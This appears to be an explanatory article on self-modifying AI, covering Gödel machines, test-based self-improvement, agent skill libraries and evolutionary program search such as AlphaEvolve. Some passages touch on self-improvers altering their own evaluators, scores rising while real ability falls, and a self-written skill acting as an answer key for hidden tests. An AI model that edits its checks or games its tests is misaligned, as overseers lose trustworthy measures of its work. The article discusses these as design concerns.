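# Self-modifying AI by added modules and evolved components, and how near it comes to a system that rewrites its own code

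## What it would mean for an AI system to rewrite its own code

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own parts and then runs with them. When the changes also make the system better at finding further changes, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine might be the last invention people need to make, since it could take over designing its successors.

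Researchers now use large language models to experiment with the idea. Some systems write tools or instructions, store them and reuse them later. Others keep a collection of program versions, have a language model alter them and retain the versions that score well on a test. In *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of such systems, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) define recursive self-improvement as a system modifying itself, keeping the changes, and using the updated version both for later tasks and for later modifications. This definition is broad enough to cover a machine that rebuilds itself from the ground up and, on a generous reading, a program that saves notes and consults them when it next revises them. Telling such cases apart requires knowing what parts a system has and which of them an edit changes.

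### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent, such as one that fixes software bugs, is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps and acts on its surroundings between them. Its language model is a foundation model, a large trained network that takes in and produces text. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted by training rather than written by hand.

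The model by itself can only produce text. An ordinary program, the scaffold, manages its inputs and outputs. Zhou and colleagues call this program the harness. When the scaffold receives a bug report, it assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the report and a list of tools. The model replies with text requesting, say, a search of the source files. The scaffold runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a fix or the scaffold reaches its limit on steps. Tools are the operations the scaffold can run on request. Memory is whatever the scaffold saves outside the prompt and can fetch for a later task. A skill is a saved package of instructions for one kind of job, sometimes with scripts attached.

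Other parts of the system usually sit outside the running agent. The training code produced the weights. The evaluator tests or scores each version of the agent to decide how good it is. For the bug-fixer, it might use a few hundred old bugs, each with hidden tests that a correct fix must pass. The outer loop picks a version, has it changed, sends the changed version to the evaluator and stores the result.

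| Part | What an edit to it changes |
|---|---|
| Memory | The facts the agent has at hand in later tasks |
| Instructions and skills | How the model goes about a task |
| Tools | What the agent can observe and do |
| Scaffold code | The order of steps, the number of attempts, what goes into each prompt |
| Weights | What the model can do, in every task and under any scaffold |
| Training code | The weights of the next model; today's agent stays as it was |
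| Evaluator | Which later changes survive |
| Outer loop | Which versions get altered, how, and how often |

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, stress the difference between editing a model's weights and editing its training code. If a system lowers its learning rate (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights), trains for a while and gets a better model, the evidence supports adopting that model. It does not show that the new learning rate will produce better models in future runs, because a single run can turn out well by chance. To support the new training procedure, the system would have to repeat training at both learning rates with different random seeds and compare the average results.

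The phrase "rewrites its own code" doesn't fit well with an agent made of a scaffold and model weights. The scaffold is ordinary code, which a model that can program can read and edit. The weights can't be read line by line, yet most of the agent's ability lies in them. An agent could replace every line of its scaffold and still call the same frozen model, meaning one whose weights stay the same.

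### Self-modifying code and the seed AI

In ordinary computing, self-modifying code means a program that overwrites its own instructions in memory as it runs. IBM demonstrated a machine with this ability in January 1948. On later IBM mainframes, a typical use was in a subroutine that had to open a file only on its first call. The programmer put an instruction that does nothing at the top. On the first call, the subroutine opened the file and replaced that instruction with a jump past the file-opening step, so later calls didn't have to check whether the file had been opened.

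Tricks like this saved memory and time when both were scarce. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, a 2013 interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the computer scientist explained that programmers mostly gave them up because memory became cheap and the technique caused errors. It still has a few uses. The Linux kernel patches its own instructions at start-up to suit the processor it is running on, and some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection.

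In all of these cases a programmer worked out the changes, or the rule for making them, in advance, and the program does not search for better ones. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, accordingly distinguishes plain self-modification, which improves nothing, from self-improvement, such as software that tunes itself to its users, and from recursive self-improvement. Only recursive self-improvement could replace the original algorithm with a completely different one, and do so more than once.

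In AI, self-modification also does not require a program to change while it runs. An agent that writes a new version of its source file, stops, and restarts from the new file has modified itself, even though none of its instructions changed while it was running. The Linux kernel does overwrite its own instructions while running, but this does not change its methods for finding improvements.

The most ambitious version of the AI sense is the seed AI. LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky and defines it as an artificial general intelligence that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and pass the human level after many rounds of rewriting. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) argued that a modest start could be enough because a system with any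 general intelligence can use it to build further complexity. He contrasted this with biological evolution, which builds a complex part only if each step gives an immediate advantage, while a designer with foresight can change several parts together.

However, the definition leaves out how a seed AI would verify that a proposed rewrite is an improvement. It must do this before switching to the new code, since a bad rewrite may damage the ability it would need to detect the mistake.

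### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine that may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that searches for rewrites, if it first proves that the rewrite is useful. The machine is named after Kurt Gödel, the logician who constructed self-referential formal statements in 1931. It is a mathematical design, and nobody has built a full version.

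Its life consists of time steps from 1 to $T$. The initial software, $p$, has two components that share the machine's time. A problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm, however mediocre. A proof searcher looks for provably good changes to $p$. A utility function sets the goal, typically

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\Big|\; s, Env\right]$$

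Here $s$ is the complete state of the machine's storage, $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $E_{\mu}$ is the expected value under a probability distribution $\mu$ that governs how the environment reacts. Utility is the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's lifetime. It accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, because that time is part of the lifetime.

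The proof searcher reasons from axioms, statements that it may take for granted. They cover:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the contents of storage;
- the rewards and costs attached to inputs, outputs and computation;
- whatever is known about the environment, which may be no more than a class of possible probability distributions;
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings;
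- the initial contents of storage, including the text of $p$ itself;
- the utility function.

Schmidhuber argues that a program can contain a full description of itself without any fundamental problem, although this sounds circular, because programs that can print their own text already exist.

Listing all proofs in order of length would take time exponential in the length of the proof wanted. The searcher instead runs small programs that write proofs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques. Each technique $w$ has a prior probability $P(w)$, which can favour short programs. In phase $i$ the searcher runs every technique with $P(w) \geq 2^{-i}$ for at most $2^{i}P(w)$ steps, then moves to the next phase and doubles the allowance. A technique can touch the proof only through six fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, and this makes it impossible to slip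 in a false step. One of the six lets the technique put forward a piece of new software, called *switchprog*. Another checks whether the last line proved is the target theorem:

$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1),\, Env(t_1)] \;>\; u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0),\, Env(t_1)]$$

The left side is the expected utility if the machine sets a certain bit to 1 at a moment $t_1$ in the near future and gives control to *switchprog*. The right side is the expected utility if it leaves the bit at 0 and carries on. If a technique proves the theorem with enough time left before $t_1$, the machine sets the bit and hands over control. *Switchprog* may then rewrite everything except a few areas reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

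The right-hand side matters most to the argument because, if the system keeps its current code, the proof searcher keeps running and might later find a better rewrite. The theorem therefore compares switching now with waiting for any rewrite the current searcher could still find. Schmidhuber calls a switch that passes this comparison globally optimal.

The same reasoning explains why the machine can replace its own proof searcher. The searcher is part of $p$, which the axioms describe, so proofs can be about the searcher. Some of these proofs would be easy. If a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines and takes a negligible fraction of the machine's life to carry out, a proof need only show which of the two utilities is larger, without computing either. The machine might even delete the searcher in an environment where the best policy is to press one lever forever,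 since further searching would be a waste. It may also change its utility function, but only if the change scores better under the old one, which rules out swapping a hard goal for an easy one that promises large rewards. No second system has to check that the new improver is sound, because the proof must already account for all the later changes that the switch makes possible.

The optimality holds only relative to the chosen utility function, the machine's initial searcher and its axioms, which must be consistent. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a valid proof can lead the machine to make a harmful rewrite. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever rewrite itself. If it never finds a proof, it keeps running its mediocre problem solver and also spends computing time on the search.

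### Where proof runs out

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. With limited power, it also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber argued that humans cannot do much either where no proof exists. This argument seems hasty, because engineers routinely adopt improvements based on trials rather than proof, and some of those improvements are real.

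*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) works out how much is lost by requiring proof. It treats agents as programs and considers any automatic gate, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. A program scores 1 if it halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. Even with this simple score, no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else. Given a program $p$ with score 0, one can build a program $q$ that runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ by $q$. If the gate accepts, $q$ outputs 0, so the gate has accepted a change that improves nothing. If the gate rejects, $q$ outputs 1, so the gate has rejected a real improvement.

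A gate that requires proof never accepts a change that isn't an improvement, but it must reject some that are. Moser and colleagues show that it does so infinitely often. Proving that $q$ improves on $p$ requires proving that $p$ scores 0, which can require proving that $p$ runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove all such facts. These are worst-case results about all possible programs, so they don't rule out gates that work well in restricted settings.

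Real systems run into trouble much earlier. According to Wu and colleagues, the difficulty lies in obtaining the required model and proof for a change to a complex learning system. Probability is not an obstacle in itself, because axioms can express it. For the bug-fixing agent, the axioms would have to describe billions of weights, the operating system and the people who will file bug reports next month. The theorem to prove might be that a reworded instruction causes this network to write better fixes, and nobody knows how to prove a statement of that kind about a large network. In 2013, Steunebrink told MIRI that his work on an implementation of the Gödel machine was still going on.

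### Tests in place of proofs

A system can also test a change by running the new version, rather than first proving that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber did this in the 1990s with the success-story algorithm, which let a learner modify the way it modified itself and from time to time undid any changes that had not led to faster accumulation of reward. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, likewise uses benchmark scores where the original Gödel machine uses proofs, and it runs on frozen models, as *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) notes.

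The way the tests are run determines how much of the old guarantee remains. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, a system adopts a change only when fresh test data give strong enough evidence that it is an improvement. Attempt number $k$ gets an error allowance of $\delta/[k(k+1)]$. These allowances never add up to more than $\delta$, so the chance of adopting any change that is not an improvement stays below $\delta$, which might be 5%, over the whole run. The guarantee covers only improvement on the declared test. Unlike the target theorem, it involves no comparison between the change and what further searching might find.

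Such evidence can require many trials. Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sample size that suffices under one simple test. With $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives about 51,000 paired trials for an 80% chance of confirming a real gain of two percentage points at the first attempt, and about 2,000 for a gain of ten points. Sharper tests can require fewer trials, but a benchmark of a few hundred tasks will often be too small to distinguish a small improvement from luck. One of their simulations tested a policy of adopting whatever looked better on eight sampled tasks. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs, each with 40 rounds, the policy adopted at least one change that was not an improvement, though that count includes changes that made no difference.

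Even if a program's performance is measured perfectly, it is guaranteed to improve only on what is measured. Moser and colleagues describe a program tested on a set of tasks under a time limit. Each update makes the program fast enough to solve one more task within the limit, but breaks another that it could previously solve only slowly. The measured score rises with every update, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time falls.

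Relying on tests rather than proofs also changes what a system can safely edit. A Gödel machine can use a proof under its old rules to justify adopting new ones. Wu and colleagues put the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of how much of the error allowance has been used in a protected layer that no candidate can alter, because a test result obtained under one rule is not evidence about a change to that rule.

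When tests determine which changes a system keeps, improvement resembles breeding, and the terms for it come from evolutionary computing. Variation means making altered copies. Older methods altered programs at random, whereas a language model can make several connected edits towards one goal, which provides some of the foresight that Yudkowsky found missing in evolution. Selection means choosing, usually by score, which versions to keep and which to alter next. The archive stores earlier versions, and a lineage is one version and its descendants. A system that always builds on its latest version produces a single chain, while one that returns to earlier versions in the archive produces a branching tree. Open-ended search keeps versions for being new or different, even when they score below the best, because a mediocre version may be a necessary step towards a good one.

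### Four questions for any system

*On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes the automated tuning of machine-learning systems as partial self-modification inside a fixed framework. The description fits most systems built since, which differ in where the fixed framework begins. Zhou and colleagues sort methods along nine dimensions. Four questions matter most for judging how near a system comes to rewriting itself.

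1. **Which part can change?** In a Gödel machine it is all of the software. In an agent it may be a folder of notes, the scaffold or the weights.
2. **Who writes the change?** It may be the agent itself, a separate model, a random procedure or a programmer.
3. **Who accepts it?** A proof checker, a benchmark, a model acting as reviewer or a person can hold the gate. The impossibility result of Moser and colleagues covers automatic gates only, so it places no limit on a person. It also matters whether the system can edit the gate.
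4. **Does the changed part write the next change?** Suppose the bug-fixing agent improves its file-search tool and then uses that tool to work on its own scaffold. The improvement has entered the process that produces improvements, if only slightly. If a separate, unchanging model writes every edit, the agent can get better at fixing bugs for a hundred rounds and the hundredth edit will come from the same editor as the first.

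## Adding tools and skills to a fixed core

The simplest way for an agent to extend itself is to write something new and keep it. The bug-fixing agent might write a script that lists every place where a program calls a given function, test it on a few files and save it. On a later bug, it can run the script with one command instead of working out the search again. The frozen model and the loop that calls it form a fixed core. The agent keeps its additions outside that core, in a skill library, a collection of reusable code and instructions.

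*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model's weights. If a saved script turns out badly, deleting it restores the earlier agent. Developers can also add modules inside the network, such as adapters, but these change what the model itself computes.

### How Voyager built its library

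An early example is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The game sets no goal. Players gather materials and make tools, and better tools give access to harder materials. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built the agent around OpenAI's GPT-4, which they could send prompts to but did not retrain. It works in a cycle:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's surroundings, its possessions and its record of past successes and failures.
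2. A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, drafts general advice on the task. The system converts the advice and the state of the game into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then fetches the five stored skills whose descriptions have the closest embeddings.
3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function can call the fetched skills as well as the game's basic commands.
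4. The function runs in the game. GPT-4 receives any error messages and feedback, such as a note that two planks are missing, and revises the code. After four failed rounds the agent moves on to another task.
5. A second copy of GPT-4 looks at the agent's state and judges whether the task succeeded. If it did, the system stores the function under the embedding of its description.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. A version without the library tended to level off in the later stages. The library also helped in a new world, where the agent started with no items and faced four unfamiliar tasks. It needed 18 to 21 rounds on average with its stored skills and 26 to 36 without them. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all twelve of its attempts at these tasks but succeeded in four of twelve when given Voyager's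 library. The runs were few, but the result suggests that a library can be useful to agents other than the one that wrote it.

The same model writes and judges the skills, so the check on what enters the library is only as good as the core. When Wang and colleagues removed the judging step, the number of items the agent found fell by 73%. The judge also made mistakes, such as failing to recognise spider string as evidence that the agent had beaten a spider. Such a mistake keeps a good skill out of the library, and the opposite mistake would let a bad one in.

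### When a skill pays for itself

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, divided the work between a strong model and a cheap one. The tool maker, GPT-4, writes a general Python function from three solved examples of one type of problem. It then converts three more examples into calls to the function and checks the answers. If a check fails, the tool maker can correct the call but not the function. It then packages the function with the sample calls. The tool user, GPT-3.5, uses this package to convert each new problem into a call.

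For a puzzle about the order of five objects, GPT-4 wrote a function that tries all 120 possible orders and picks the one that fits the clues. A cheaper model then only has to translate the clues into the function's format. Cai and colleagues report that, across several reasoning tasks, this pairing performed as well as using GPT-4 for both roles, at a much lower cost. They also describe a third model, the dispatcher, which checks whether an existing tool fits an incoming problem. If none does, a strong model or a person solves the problem, and the system saves the problem until it has enough similar ones to make a new tool.

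Whether making a tool is worthwhile depends on how often the agent will reuse it. Suppose, as an invented example, that solving a certain job afresh costs 8,000 tokens, the pieces of text by which providers measure and charge for a model's work. Writing and testing a skill for the job costs 20,000 tokens, and each reuse costs 2,000. After $n$ reuses, the skill has saved tokens overall if

$$20{,}000 + 2{,}000\,n < 8{,}000\,n$$

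This holds when $n$ is greater than 3.33, so the skill first saves tokens overall on the fourth reuse. After three reuses the agent has used 26,000 tokens, compared with 24,000 for fresh solutions. After four it has used 28,000 instead of 32,000.

The calculation holds only if every reuse works. If a quarter of them fail and the agent must then solve the job afresh, the average reuse takes 4,000 tokens, and the skill brings no net saving until the sixth. The library also uses tokens on jobs it doesn't help with. If looking through the descriptions takes 500 tokens per job, 40 jobs with no matching skill use 20,000 tokens, as many as writing the skill did. An agent therefore needs some idea of its future work to judge which skills are worth writing.

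### Tools written in the middle of a task

A tool can also be worth making for a single job. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Live-SWE-agent*, started with a bug-fixing agent of about 100 lines of code whose only tool was the command line. They kept its loop unchanged and changed only what the model reads. To the opening prompt they added instructions for writing a tool as a script, with a note that the tool need not be general. They also added a short message after every step, telling the model to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

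Some of the resulting tools were improved versions of ordinary commands. The standard command for replacing text in a file reports success even if the text isn't there, so the model may carry on as though it had made the change. One of the agent's own editing tools prints a warning when the text is missing. Other tools were useful for only one bug, such as a script that decodes a library catalogue file format so that the model can read the test data. The need for that script became clear only during the work, so nobody could have supplied it at the start.

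On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, the tool-making agent solved 75.4% with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as its model, compared with 70.6% for the original agent. The average cost per problem rose from $0.56 to $0.68. Xia and colleagues used 50 of the problems to separate the effects of the two changes. The agent solved 62% with neither, 64% with the new opening prompt alone and 76% with both. The gain of about five percentage points on the full set is a better guide to the size of the benefit, because the rise from 64% to 76% amounts to only six problems.

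The effect also depends heavily on the model. Permission to make tools raised GPT-5's score on the 50 problems from 60% to 68%, but lowered the score of GPT-5-Nano, a much smaller model, from 44% to 14%. The smaller model did not understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools when a task ends, so it starts every task from the same state. Xia and colleagues suggest saving the useful tools as skills, which would make these changes last across tasks.

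### Packaged skills

In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic introduced Agent Skills, a standard format for packaging saved know-how. Each skill is a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which contains a name, a one-line description and then instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, templates and reference documents. At first, the agent's prompt includes only the names and descriptions, and the agent loads the full text of a skill that seems to fit the job. This keeps the prompt short even when many skills are available. Some products also distribute skills inside plugins, installable bundles that can add tools too.

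Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and 2,014,000 a few months later, though the larger figure may include duplicates from different sources. They downloaded about 767,000 of them. Some 60% of those consisted of the SKILL.md file alone, and Markdown, a format for plain written text, was far more common than any programming language. Most public skills are therefore closer to short manuals than to programs. Their effect depends on how the model interprets them, unlike Voyager's functions, which run the same way whichever model calls them.

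### Skills from people and skills from the model

Li and colleagues also measured how much skills help. Their benchmark has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and natural science, and each attempt is graded pass or fail by automatic tests. They ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold three times on every task, both without skills and with human-curated skills. The curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

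The gain came from specific procedures that the models did not reliably supply themselves. One task was to identify stations at risk of flooding from records of river flow. Without skills, agents improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the curated skill, which named the statistical distribution that the United States Geological Survey uses for this purpose and gave the function calls to fit it.

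These figures do not estimate the benefit on an arbitrary job, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and the researchers chose skills from the top quarter for quality. Skills also lengthen the prompt, and the study did not compare them with irrelevant text of the same length.

Li and colleagues then tested skills that the model wrote itself. In one session, they gave an agent a task and a skill named skill-creator, Anthropic's guide to writing skills. They told the agent to write skills for that type of task without solving the task directly. In a second session, an agent tried to solve the task with only those skills. They ran this test on coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

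| Agent and model | No skills | Skills written by the model | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none, and the reasons are unclear. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the generated skills. But an unread skill should barely change an agent's score, so this does not explain why both agents fell by more than 11 points. Missing runs explain little of the drop either, since at most 8 of 261 were missing for any agent.

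In Claude Code, writing the skills and solving the task shared one trial, and the writing sometimes left too little of the trial for the solving. On one task, the writer produced a correct file but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task, and the trial ended before the solver delivered anything. The experiment is stronger evidence that such skills fail to help than that they do harm.

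The deficit was much smaller on an earlier version of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that self-written skills lowered scores on that version by an average of 1.3 points across seven combinations of agent and model. The benchmark has changed between releases, so the two figures don't show that models have become worse at writing skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that only 79 of the current 87 tasks appear in one earlier set of 86, and some of those 79 have been altered.

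The test also differs from Voyager, which saves a function after it has worked. The skill writers in SkillsBench had to write a procedure before anyone had carried it out. The poor scores are therefore evidence against asking a model for expertise in advance, but much weaker evidence against saving a solution that has passed a test.

### Finding the right skill

In most benchmark runs, an agent has a few suitable skills at hand. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that this makes SkillsBench unrealistic. In one of their examples, the task is to count days of flooding. Its three skills contain instructions for downloading the water levels, the exact web address of the flood thresholds and code for the counting, which together nearly spell out the solution. Li and colleagues say they screen out skills that contain answers to a specific task,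 but expertise is hard to distinguish from an answer when a task consists mainly of knowing the procedure.

Liu and colleagues collected 34,198 public skills and tested the agent in progressively harder settings, running 84 of the SkillsBench tasks three times in each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored as follows.

| What the agent had | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Curated skills, with instructions to load them all | 55.4% |
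| Curated skills, with the choice left to the agent | 51.2% |
| Curated skills mixed with others found by search | 43.5% |
| A search of the whole collection, curated skills included | 40.1% |
| The same search with the curated skills removed | 38.4% |
| No skills | 35.4% |

Much of the loss occurred before any searching. In the second setting, the agent loaded all the curated skills in only 49% of its runs, although it had been given them. Adding other skills reduced this to 31%. Searching caused a further loss, because even the best search method placed only 65.5% of the curated skills in its top five results. Without the curated skills, the remaining benefit was three points, about eight runs out of 252, which could easily be chance. Two other models, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5, scored slightly lower with retrieved skills than with none.

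An agent can recover part of the loss by rewriting the skills it retrieves. In one experiment, Claude read the retrieved skills, attempted the task, and then combined the useful parts into new skills before starting again. This raised its score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but without them the score went from 38.4% to 37.9%. Liu and colleagues conclude that rewriting makes good material more useful but does little to generate knowledge that the material lacks. The method also requires a full practice attempt on every task, which uses up much of the effort that reuse is supposed to save.

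### Faulty skills and conflicting advice

A stored mistake can do more damage than a fresh one because the agent repeats it, often without checking. Li and colleagues describe a task of reading vital signs from a radar signal. The curated skill ran several checks on its result. The self-written skill left out one of these checks, and its limits on plausible values were so loose that it did not flag its own implausible output. In another task, a model wrote firmly in its skill that measurements were in millimetres, and the skill's script converted them by a factor of 1,000. Both solving agents ran the script without question. The researchers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading too, so the example shows unquestioning reuse more clearly than it shows an error.

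A skill can also score well for the wrong reason. Self-written skills succeeded most clearly on a task about a web page whose layout shifted, but the model wrote that skill while it had access to the page. The skill named the exact components at fault and listed the page elements that the hidden test would check, so it was close to an answer key for that page and would be of little use on another.

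Building skills from other skills makes reliability more important. Suppose each stored function works 95% of the time and failures are independent. A new skill that needs ten of these functions will work about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Testing the new skill can reveal a failure, but the agent must still find out which of the ten functions caused it. Repairing a shared function may also break other skills that relied on its old behaviour.

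Conflicts can arise even when every skill is sound. Li and colleagues found that tasks with one to three curated skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The two groups contained different tasks, so the number of skills may not have caused the difference. Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the tasks and the useful skills the same and adding other skills.

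Some skills replace a better approach that the model would have taken on its own. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, the average score was lower with curated skills than without. Some of these skills prescribed heavy procedures where a simple one would do, and others led the agent to software that it could not debug. The largest loss was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so some of the 13 losses may be due to chance. In the earlier version, *SoK* reports a loss of 39.3 points on one task and attributes the worst cases to skills that gave conflicting guidance on tasks the model already did well.

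### Does a general programming language make growth unlimited?

Wang and colleagues chose code for Voyager's skills partly because programs are universal. A general-purpose language such as Python or JavaScript can express any computation that a computer can carry out, given enough time and memory. This suggests an argument that an agent whose core never changes could still gain any computable ability, provided it can add any program to its library and the library can grow without limit.

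A fixed core can gain a lot from code. A model that makes mistakes when comparing 120 possible orderings on its own can call a function that compares them all correctly. But the agent may not find a useful program even if one exists. With 100 available characters, there are $10^{400}$ possible texts of 200 characters, and only a tiny fraction are useful programs. A language model avoids searching most of these texts by proposing code similar to what it learned in training. This also makes it unlikely to propose a useful program that resembles nothing in its training data.

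The core must also recognise when it has written a good program. The impossibility result of Moser and colleagues rules out a perfect automatic check for all programs, and Voyager's judge made errors on much easier questions. The core then has to notice when a stored program fits the job at hand. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, it often failed to do so with five skills on offer. Because an agent can read only a small part of its library at a time and often picks the wrong part, an unlimited library is of little use to it.

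A defender of the argument can reply that modules may also take over these duties. One program could search the library, another could generate tests, and a third could train a better model or run a better agent. The original core would then be only a starting point. The theory of computation doesn't rule this out, and it is the strongest argument for expecting a lot from a fixed core. But the core would have to write such a program, judge correctly that it is better, and hand over control to it.

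There is little evidence that improvement builds on itself through skills alone. It should be most likely to do so with skill-creator, a module for making modules. When Liu and colleagues had Claude use skill-creator to improve retrieved skills without seeing the target task, scores moved from 40.1% to 42.0% with curated skills in the collection, and from 38.4% to 37.4% without them. Skill-creator came from Anthropic and did not change during the experiment. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey not yet peer reviewed, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find that existing systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but they do not find that anyone has shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement.

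Replacing the core, by contrast, made a large difference in Voyager. The agent found 5.7 times as many items with GPT-4 writing the code as with GPT-3.5, although both models used the same universal programming language.

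## Evolving programs against an outside score

An agent with a skill library writes code for its own later use, whereas an evolutionary system evolves programs to solve a problem that people have set. Users supply a starting program and an evaluator that scores any attempt. The system makes altered copies of the program, keeps the promising ones and alters those again. The programs can change almost completely, but the system itself stays fixed.

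Genetic programming, which computer scientists developed in the 1980s and 1990s, ran this kind of search without language models. It kept a pool of programs and made new ones by mutation, which changed a random part of one program, and crossover, which swapped parts between two. In a program that finds an average by dividing a total by a count, a mutation might turn the division into a subtraction or replace the count with an unrelated number. Researchers could design the rules so that every altered program would run, but most random edits still stopped the program from doing what it was supposed to do. The method worked best on small programs, such as formulas that fit a set of measurements.

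Language models provide much better edits. A model trained on a large amount of code can propose replacing an average with a median because a few extreme values distort the result. Ren and colleagues explain that earlier self-improving systems had to search vast spaces of low-level code. Many of a language model's proposals still fail, so the evaluator remains essential.

### One cycle of the search

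A typical problem is to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that handles such problems in a repeated cycle:

1. The system picks a parent program from its archive, along with a few other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
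2. It puts these programs, their scores and the user's instructions into a prompt. The language model replies with an edit, which consists of a passage to find in the parent and a passage to replace it with.
3. The system applies the edit and runs the new program, which outputs 26 centres and 26 radii.
4. The evaluator checks that the circles stay inside the square and don't overlap. If they pass, the sum of the radii is the score.
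5. The system stores the program with its score, and later cycles can use it as a parent.

The user marks the blocks of code that the model may edit. Everything else, including the scoring function, stays the same. If a full test takes a lot of compute, the evaluator can start with an easy one and stop if the program does badly.

For many mathematical problems, Novikov and colleagues evolved programs that search for an answer rather than programs that contain one. Each program received the best answer found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs that made large gains from a poor start tended to do best early on, and programs suited to fine adjustments did best later. The final answer often came from several programs run in succession.

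### Keeping different kinds of program alive

If the system always edited its highest-scoring program, nearly all later versions would share the same basic approach, and the search could get stuck.

One remedy is to divide the archive into islands, separate populations that evolve mostly on their own. Programs occasionally move between islands, which spreads good ideas without letting one lineage take over everywhere at once.

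Another is MAP-Elites, which divides programs into a grid of niches by some feature other than their score and keeps the best program in each niche. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such features. Suppose a long circle-packing program scores 2.62 and a short one scores 2.50. If the feature is length, the short program survives because it competes only with other short programs. A later edit to it may produce a program that scores higher than the long one.

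AlphaEvolve's archive draws on both methods. The system can also use several scores at once, and Novikov and colleagues found that this often improved results even when they cared about only one score. They suspect that programs that do well on different scores give the model more varied examples.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor at Google DeepMind. One of its tasks was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch evolved a short function that ranked the points, and a fixed program used the ranking to build the set. The evaluator checked that the set was valid and counted its points. Some of the sets were larger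 than any known before.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended the method to much larger programs. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it evolves | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many specialised chips at once |
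| Model outputs needed | Millions | Thousands |
| Gain from stronger models | None | Yes |

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two frozen models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer but better ones. The models can also suggest changes to the instructions in their own prompts, and the system evolves these instructions in a separate archive. When Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off, results on matrix multiplication got worse. The feature alters part of the process that writes later edits, but it changes only the prompt, not the models' weights, the evaluator or the rule for choosing parents.

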